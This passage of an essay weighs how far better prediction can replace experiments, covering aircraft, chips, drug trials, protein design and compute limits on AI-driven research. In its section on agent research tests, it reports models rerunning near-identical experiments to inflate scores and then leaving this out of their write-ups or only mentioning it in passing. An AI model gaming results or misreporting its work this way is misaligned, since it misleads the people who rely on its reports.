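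Omitted interactions are harder to judge. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940 in a wind of about 65 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the way a twisting deck changes the airflow around it, which can make the deck twist further. They knew the laws of motion, so a better thinker might have foreseen the collapse. But nobody can foresee an interaction by thought alone if it depends on an undiscovered fact. Designers who have left out an interaction usually don't know they have, let alone whether they could have worked it out.

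### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

For aircraft wings, the main difficulty is the amount of computation an accurate prediction needs. The equations of airflow are well known, but a program that followed every eddy would need a very fine grid. In 2000 Philippe Spalart of Boeing estimated that a full simulation of an airliner's wing would take about 10^16 grid points and wouldn't be possible until around 2080. Engineers instead use formulas for the average effect of the small eddies, with constants fitted to experiments.

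These simulations have replaced much of the testing. Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which it designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later, according to a company presentation (Boeing, 2008). Boeing (2003) had predicted that the 787 would need no more than a dozen, because engineers could try designs on a computer first and build models of only the promising ones.

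The remaining wings were still tested extensively. Boeing (2004) announced a second round of tests in four wind tunnels, two in Seattle, one in California and one in England. *Performance Testing with High Productivity*, by Griffiths and Wright, describes later tests of the 787's wing with the flaps out for take-off and landing, when the airflow is especially hard to compute. According to the paper, a 1% rise in the ratio of lift to drag at take-off lets the aircraft carry about 1,270 kg more or fly about 280 km further. An error of a few per cent therefore doesn't matter when engineers are discarding bad wings, but it is expensive when the manufacturer is promising an airline how much its new aircraft will carry.

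Parts of the 787 also failed at loads that a computer model had predicted they would bear. In 2009, shortly before the planned first flight, engineers bent the wings of a test airframe and found damage where the wings join the body. The aircraft first flew about six months late.

Testing can miss an interaction too, if the test doesn't reproduce it. Boeing had estimated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about one in 20,000. Regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. American investigators found that heat from a short circuit in one cell had spread to its neighbours, which hadn't happened in Boeing's tests.

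### Chips that rarely work first time

Chip designers have an easier job in one respect, because people invented the rules of digital logic and know them exactly. They also simulate heavily before manufacturing anything. Yet in Siemens EDA's industry survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first version worked well enough to go into production without another manufacturing round. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 24% for 2022 and 32% for 2020.

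The long decline is less certain than it looks because Siemens EDA, which sells software for checking chips, changed how it recruited participants in 2024, making earlier and later figures hard to compare. The drop since 2024 is better evidence because the recruitment method stayed the same. According to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, Siemens EDA's summary of the findings, 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips. That implies a margin of error of two or three percentage points in the latest figure of 5%. Many of them were building processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips, so the figure may not represent the whole industry.

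The figure does not mean that 95% of first chips are useless. Most of a chip can work while one fault forces a new version, and a complicated design has many places for a fault. Suppose that each decision in a design is right with a probability of 99.9%, and that errors are independent. A chip with *n* decisions has no faults with probability

0.999^*n*

The success rate is 14.4% for about 1,940 decisions and 5% for about 3,000. Designers who are as careful as ever and have equally good software could therefore see their success rate fall by two thirds because they attempted a chip about one and a half times as complicated.

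Engineers cannot check everything in advance. A chip with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. Simulating a chip running its real software is also slow. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second takes about 12 days to cover one second of operation for a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second. Mathematical proofs can cover all the states at once, but only for properties that someone has thought to write down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products in which each part passes its own checks but the whole still fails because of interactions among the hardware, software and power supply. Different teams may own these parts and may never write their assumptions about one another's parts into a specification.

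More thought could help a lot in chip design. Much of the missing information can be worked out from what somebody on the project already knows, and an AI able to read the entire design could notice where two teams have made conflicting assumptions. AI systems already write tests and help find faults. Engineers will still need to measure the physical properties of the manufactured chip, such as small variations between transistors.

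### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether the stockpile is still safe and reliable, and whether they need an explosive test to be sure. They rely on inspections of individual weapons, laboratory experiments and some of the world's largest computer simulations.

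This may be the most ambitious attempt anyone has made to replace testing with simulation, but the models still depend on past experiments. The country carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992, and scientists still check their programs against the results. They mostly study how a tested design changes as it ages or as engineers replace its parts. A simulation is much safer to rely on for small departures from known cases than for something entirely new. The AI weather models had the same difficulty, forecasting ordinary storms well but failing on storms stronger than any in their training data.

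The laboratories also kept doing experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. One uncertainty was how plutonium ages, because until recently nobody had any that was more than a few decades old. Without measurements, scientists could have argued indefinitely about how long the plutonium parts would last, so researchers prepared samples that age faster than normal and measured how they changed. In 2006 an independent panel reviewed the work and concluded that most of the parts would last at least a century.

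It is hard for outsiders to tell how well the approach works, because the laboratories can't check their predictions against the outcome without running the test they are trying to avoid. The laboratories' confidence depends on the old data, on independent teams checking one another's calculations, and on keeping the weapons close to designs that worked.

### Where drugs fail

No one has equations that describe a whole patient. Before a drug is given to people, researchers have tested it on cells and animals and believe it will work. Most such drugs still fail, according to a count by the American trade group BIO and its partners of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

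| Stage | Main question | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to help patients? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help in a large comparison with a placebo or another treatment? | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying these shares gives just under 8%, so about one drug in 13 that enters human trials reaches the market. Some of the others failed for commercial reasons. In a separate count of failures in phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015, about half occurred because the drug didn't work well enough and a quarter because of safety problems.

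Phase 2 eliminates the most drugs because it is usually the first real test of the idea behind the treatment. A drug may bind as intended to its target, the molecule it is meant to affect. But if that target has little to do with the disease, the patient won't improve, no matter how well the drug's shape fits the target.

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, shows how a test can miss an interaction that no one knows about. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients after animal tests had suggested that it was safe. Seven developed liver failure. Five of them died, and two survived with transplants. Scientists later found a likely reason, which was unknown in 1993. A protein in human cells carries the drug into the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, but the corresponding protein in mice doesn't.

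Even the published evidence that starts a drug project is often unreliable. The review *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes how Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis tried to confirm the main findings of 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with only six. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites an estimate that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in people. An AI that reads every paper inherits these errors. It might flag a result that has odd statistics or conflicts with other papers, but somebody would have to repeat the experiment to be sure.

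Detecting rare side effects requires a minimum number of patients. If a drug harms one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A better theory of how the drug works might reduce that number by helping doctors identify which patients to watch, but only if the theory holds in people.

### A better test or a bigger search

Drug companies have become far better at making and screening molecules, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley offer an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) based on predictive validity, which is how closely a candidate's result in a test matches its value in people. They measure it with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

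A simplified version of their calculation shows why *ρ* matters so much. Suppose that the true quality of candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and so do their scores on a screening test. A company tests *n* candidates and develops the one with the highest score. On average, the true quality of that drug is

*Q* = *ρ* × *M*(*n*)

where *M*(*n*) is the average height of the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. *M* grows very slowly. It is 3.24 for a thousand draws, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.38 for a hundred thousand, because candidates far out on the curve are so rare. The table gives *Q*.

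| Candidates tested | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.94 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises *Q* from 1.62 to 1.93. Improving the correlation to 0.6 with the same 1,000 candidates raises it slightly more. With 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, improving the correlation by 0.1 raises *Q* nearly as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. In Scannell and Bosley's fuller model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can also offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company can screen for its money.

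They also suggest why progress in screening didn't make drugs cheaper. Once a good test has led to effective drugs, researchers tend to have less need for it. Killing bacteria in a dish predicts fairly well whether an antibiotic will work in a patient, so researchers found good antibiotics decades ago, and many are now cheap. The diseases that still lack treatments, such as Alzheimer's, tend to be those whose laboratory tests predict poorly. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because few companies know how well their own tests predict results in patients.

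For the same reason, the model doesn't show that intelligence can substitute for trials. Researchers need results from patients to find out how well results in mice predict them. A capable AI could learn a lot from past trials, including failures that companies haven't published, but after that it would need new human data.

Better laboratory experiments can supply part of the answer without risking patients. In 2014 researchers gave fialuridine to mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells, and these mice did develop liver damage. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on chips lined with living human liver cells. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that harm the liver and wrongly flagged none of the others. Many of the harmful drugs had reached patients despite animal testing.

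### Drugs designed with AI

Drugs described as "AI-designed" vary widely in how much of the design AI did. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is among the most thoroughly AI-designed drugs to have reached patients. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's software used data on gene activity and published research to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK. Another program then proposed molecules to block it. Even so, chemists had to make and test about 80 of these molecules to find the drug.

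In June 2025 Insilico and its collaborators published a trial of rentosertib with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out on average 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost 20. This is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But the margins of error for the two groups overlap, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the software chose a good target.

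Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has much stronger results, but AI contributed less to it. The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it using physics-based simulations, helped by machine learning, to estimate how tightly each variant of a molecule would bind to a protein called TYK2. People had already chosen this target. Evidence from human genetics supported it, and in 2022 American regulators approved a rival drug that blocks the same protein. Takeda, which bought zasocitinib, announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients had at least 90% clearer skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin.

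Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a molecule, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find out what causes a disease. Recursion, another AI drug company, used software that analyzes images of cells to select an existing compound, REC-994, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. Brain scans from the first year of a phase 2 trial showed hopeful signs, but longer-term data did not confirm them, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

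A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2. AI may therefore be better at making molecules that people can tolerate than at choosing ones that treat their disease. With only ten molecules tested in phase 2, the results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

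### Proteins that bind

Prediction has replaced far more testing in the design of binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Researchers used to find binders by screening enormous collections of molecules. When they began designing them from scratch, they often had to test tens of thousands of designs for each target, and fewer than 1% bound. In 2023, 19% of the designs made with a program called RFdiffusion bound.

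General-purpose AI models can now do part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests from November 2026 that found evidence of binding to all five targets. As 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) explains, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code, and specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. RFdiffusion's rate was higher, at 19%, but the two groups used different targets, so the figures don't show which method is better.

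OpenAI did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. Its models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, and 128 of 182 versions bound. Of 272 altered versions of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 still bound. The starting proteins already contained information from earlier experiments or evolution.

The highest success rates come from letting a general model operate the specialised programs. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude models had used such programs to design proteins for 15 targets, with little human help. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, reported that 354 of the 1,320 designs (26.8%) bound to their targets. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical for the field.

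These gains greatly reduce testing. If each design binds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many designs are needed for a 95% chance.

| Success rate | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10.9% (OpenAI) | 26 |
| 19% (RFdiffusion) | 15 |
| 26.8% (Anthropic) | 10 |

However, designs for the same target are not independent. None of Anthropic's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a flexible protein with a smooth surface, definitely bound. If each had independently had a 26.8% chance of binding, the probability of 90 failures would have been less than one in a trillion. The less capable of Anthropic's two models succeeded on TNFα, a target of several leading anti-inflammatory drugs, while the more capable one failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. A designer can therefore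 expect success on average without knowing which targets the method will fail on.

Binding suits prediction because the same physical rules apply to every protein, a laboratory can check a design within weeks and, most importantly, the programs were trained on more than 200,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over half a century. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), a new atlas covers 6.8 billion proteins and contains 1.1 billion predicted structures. The atlas can help researchers decide where to look, but treating its predictions as measurements would repeat any mistakes the model makes.

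A binder is also far from being a medicine. Anthropic calls strong binding just the first step, and it did not test whether the proteins are safe, survive in the bloodstream or treat a disease.

### Predicting what a cell will do

Predicting how a whole cell responds to a change inside it is much harder. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and their products affect one another. There are about 200 million possible pairs of these genes and more than a trillion groups of three. Experimenters will never test them all, so a program that could predict the results from a small sample would be very useful.

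In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well seven deep-learning programs could predict the effects of changing gene activity. Five of the programs had first been trained on measurements of gene activity in large numbers of cells. The test used an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The programs received all the single-gene results and the results for half of the pairs, and had to predict gene activity for the other half.

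For comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added the separate effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying them. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and the other triples it, this method predicts that both together will multiply it by six. None of the programs predicted more accurately. The simple method can't predict interactions between genes because it assumes there are none, but the programs were bad at finding them too. They also didn't consistently outperform simple methods at predicting the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data.

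Later work has challenged the result without overturning it. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a program called State, trained on data from more than 100 million altered cells. The institute reported that State made better predictions than simple methods, mainly of what a familiar change does in an unfamiliar type of cell. This is useful but easier than predicting the effects of a change no one has tried. In October 2025 Henry Miller and colleagues argued that common scoring methods are at fault. Most genes hardly respond to a typical change, so a program that always predicts the average response can score well while missing the effects of interest. Using scores designed to avoid this problem, they found that deep-learning programs do beat such uninformative predictions.

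The scoring problem also affected the Arc Institute's 2025 prediction contest, where entrants found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with biology. Miller and colleagues are right that a flawed scoring method can hide real ability. But beating a constant guess is a low standard, and doesn't show that a program can find the interactions that make these experiments necessary.

It isn't clear how much of the failure comes from missing data and how much from poor reasoning. The training data included few combinations of genes, and the measurements recorded cells at only one moment and omitted many proteins and chemical changes. A better program might extract more from these data, as happened with weather records, but weather models were trained on 40 years of frequent, consistent measurements of a single atmosphere. Cells differ between tissues, patients and laboratories, so researchers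 need to choose the right experiments as well as run more of them.

### Laboratories run by AI

If biology needs more experiments, AI can also help run them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes an automated laboratory that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein in cell extracts instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 experiments and reduced the cost by 40%, according to Buntz's *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026).

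Because GPT-5 got feedback from experiments, it only had to propose recipes good enough to learn from, not predict the best one. The method works when the result is quick and easy to measure. In Scientific American, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing experiments a "hard-hard problem" because both finding a good answer and checking it are difficult. The team made checking easier by choosing a protein that glows green, so a brighter sample meant a better recipe.

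It is uncertain how far the recipe applies beyond that protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that when researchers tried it with 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six. People also had to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals.

Robots can shorten the gap between experiments and run thousands at once, but they can't make a patient's disease progress faster. The rentosertib trial measured patients' breathing after 12 weeks. People with that lung disease typically live for three to five years after diagnosis, so finding out whether the drug helps them live longer would take years, however quickly an AI designed the trial.

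## How much does AI research depend on running experiments?

AI research avoids the slowest part of drug development, waiting to see how a disease progresses in patients, because its experiments are computer programs. Researchers change how a model learns, train it and measure how well it performs. But training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and the number of chips a company has limits how much it can use.

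The supply of chips matters more now that AI systems do part of this research themselves. If they could do all of it, a company could run thousands of copies as researchers. Each improvement in the software would let the same chips run more copies, or cleverer ones, and these would find further improvements. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether this loop could keep speeding up without new hardware. Davidson thinks the best objection is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and experiments take compute. Past some point, extra researchers would have ideas but no compute to test them. Progress would then slow, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more experiments.

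The program, the data and the starting numbers determine the result of a training run. Researchers already have all three, so in principle they could work out the result without gathering more facts about the world. Davidson mentions the extreme case of an unlimited number of AI researchers who do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no other computer. Otherwise, researchers would need a theory that predicts the result without doing the arithmetic. Existing theory rarely predicts how well a new training method will work, so researchers have to run it.

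### A fourfold ceiling

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. With equal weights on the two inputs, the version Davidson discusses is

*Y* = (½ × *L*^*ρ* + ½ × *K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *L* is research labour (human or artificial), and *K* is the compute available for experiments. All three are scaled so that their present level is 1. The number *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use *σ*% more compute per worker. The formula assumes that this elasticity is the same whatever the mix of inputs.

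Suppose the elasticity is 2/3, which makes *ρ* equal to −½, and compute stays fixed:

1. The compute term stays at ½.
2. The labour term is ½ × 1/√*L*. With 100 times as much labour, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05.
3. The speed of progress is then 1/(0.5 + 0.05)², or about 3.3 times the present speed.
4. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 1/0.5², which is 4.

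Even an unlimited number of researchers could only make progress four times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The rows hardly differ at ten times the labour, so we can infer little about where the ceiling is from the early effects of automation. The ceiling also applies only while compute stays fixed, and doubling the compute doubles the ceiling.

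### Are AI companies like factories?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, raised this objection in an essay that Davidson quotes. It said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but noted that the elasticity between labour and equipment in American manufacturing is about 0.7. With equal weights, that implies a ceiling of about 5. The estimates Davidson had heard of for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

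Davidson gives several reasons to expect more substitution in AI research. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. And AI researchers can do things a washing-machine factory can't, such as test an idea on a small model or stop a failing run early. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models.

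A sceptic could reply to the last point that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those close in size to a company's largest training run, and that these grow as that run grows. Davidson responds that over the past decade the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. One reader countered that a single company may still run as many as before, and Davidson wasn't confident about the trend within companies.

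In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He argued that compute for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while human research effort had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the elasticity were low, labour would have become so scarce relative to compute that more compute was almost useless, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it, but that share grew. Davidson agreed that this was a strong argument against the simple version of the formula, but thought it was weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

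Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, and that there is a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone could match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. At those elasticities, Davidson says, a compute shortage would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests it would matter sooner, since with a thousand times the labour, the speed at an elasticity of 0.83 is already only a third of the speed at 1. Davidson's argument shows that factories are a poor guide to AI research, but the argument for a particular ceiling is much weaker because it rests on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

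### What the companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the companies' choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would indicate that the two inputs can easily replace each other. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, high enough that there would be no ceiling.

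They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Chips were getting cheaper, but the experiments were growing in size so fast that the price of each one rose faster than wages. The estimate changed to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, more thought adds nothing to research output unless the number of experiments also increases.

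The data are too poor to choose between these answers. Companies rarely reveal how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu applied one reported ratio to every company and year: OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute, which was a third of its spending on training. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also unstable, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when they priced compute differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed, although with equal weights that ceiling would be about 325 times the present speed.

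Forecasters have built opposite assumptions into their models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly because this simplifies the calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experimental compute and notes that its model therefore can't predict when a shortage would stop the acceleration.

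### Did the big ideas need big experiments?

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. The largest model in their paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, or 672 chip-hours. That figure leaves out their other attempts, but the experiment was still small for such an important idea.

But small experiments can badly underestimate an idea's value. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. Jack Sanderson and colleagues similarly found that year that some known improvements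 helped small models immediately, and together helped as much as up to 3.5 times more compute, while others made small models worse and caught up only as the models grew.

So researchers can discover an important idea with little compute and still need a large experiment to find out how important it is. This places AI research between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications, since only some advances need near-frontier experiments.

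### Getting more from each experiment

Good research judgement can save a lot of compute. Suppose a company has 64 ideas, and testing one at full scale takes one unit of compute. Testing them all at full scale takes 64 units. The company could instead test all 64 at 1/64 of full scale, keep the better half, test those at 1/32, and continue until it tests a single idea at full scale. Each of the seven rounds uses one unit, so the whole search takes 7 units.

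The search works only if small tests rank the ideas in roughly the same order as large ones would. The first round would probably eliminate an idea of Sanderson's second kind, which harms small models and helps large ones. Drug companies have the same problem when results in mice don't predict results in patients. A researcher who understands why an idea should improve with scale can keep it in the search despite a poor early score.

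In the production function, if this kind of judgement makes each experiment twice as informative, the effect is the same as doubling *K*, and a fourfold ceiling on progress becomes an eightfold one. Adding a thousand researchers of the same quality would only bring progress closer to the old ceiling. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. This is a guess from a very small group, but it suggests they think companies get much less from their compute than they could.

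### Agents with compute to spare

Two tests in 2026 gave AI systems real research problems and enough compute to work on them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method invented by humans. SDPO trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, more than four times the chip-hours of the largest run in the transformer paper.

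GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, and Fable 5's technique did not improve on that method. Sol's method would have scored 35% if Owen and Bye had ignored how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work. Both models spent compute repeating almost identical runs to get a lucky score. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models acknowledged in their notes that the repeats would inflate their results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out.

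Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method's score. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. The test is therefore mostly evidence of weak judgement and execution. It can't rule out that a larger budget would have helped, but the models wasted part of the budget they had.

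The second test used harder questions, with no single score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for GPU experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers helped set budgets large enough for the questions and later graded the agents' work.

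They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments, and their first hypotheses were much like the authors' own. But the agents dropped the most ambitious hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

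A small test can easily lead a researcher to reject a good idea. Suppose a new method raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and a researcher compares the two versions on 100 questions each. By the usual standard of statistical significance, the comparison has only about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 1,250 questions per version. A good researcher knows that the small test provides almost no evidence, and either enlarges it or keeps the idea under consideration.

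Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers criticise the drafts. The agents' own reviewer accepted none of them in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all of these failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. But the agents had budget left and abandoned good hypotheses early, so the failures point to poor judgement much more than to a shortage of experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another evaluation of automated research, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

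These results are hard to reconcile with some of the companies' own accounts. In June, Anthropic said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research, according to The Decoder. Both could be true if the few decisions people make are the most important ones, such as when to abandon a line of work.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, staff from the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores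 on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

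A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the elasticity is 1, the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to grow four- to ninefold.
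3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. By now, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. If that is right, and experimental compute had stayed fixed, the production function implies that algorithms would improve 3.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 1 and 2.4 times as fast with an elasticity of 2/3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Both results are close to Cotra's two to three times, and the numbers are too rough to show which elasticity is right. METR's finding is therefore consistent with an elasticity of 1, which puts no limit on the speedup, and with an elasticity of 2/3, which limits it to fourfold without more compute.

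Experimental compute probably didn't stay fixed, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

In this model, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli accounts for growth in compute and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%. If Tadepalli is right, the faster progress at Anthropic came partly from running more experiments, and an AI that multiplied only the thinking would have achieved less.

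METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence, since METR saw internal data, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. A company could run one by giving some teams more AI assistance and others more experimental compute, then comparing how quickly each group improves the software.

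## Could a superintelligence do without trial and error?

A company can run a trial to find out whether its researchers are short of help or short of compute, but nobody can yet run one on a superintelligence, which might think thousands of times faster than people as well as better. People disagree about whether it would still need trial and error. They often misunderstand one another because "it wouldn't need experiments" can mean several things.

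### Four claims

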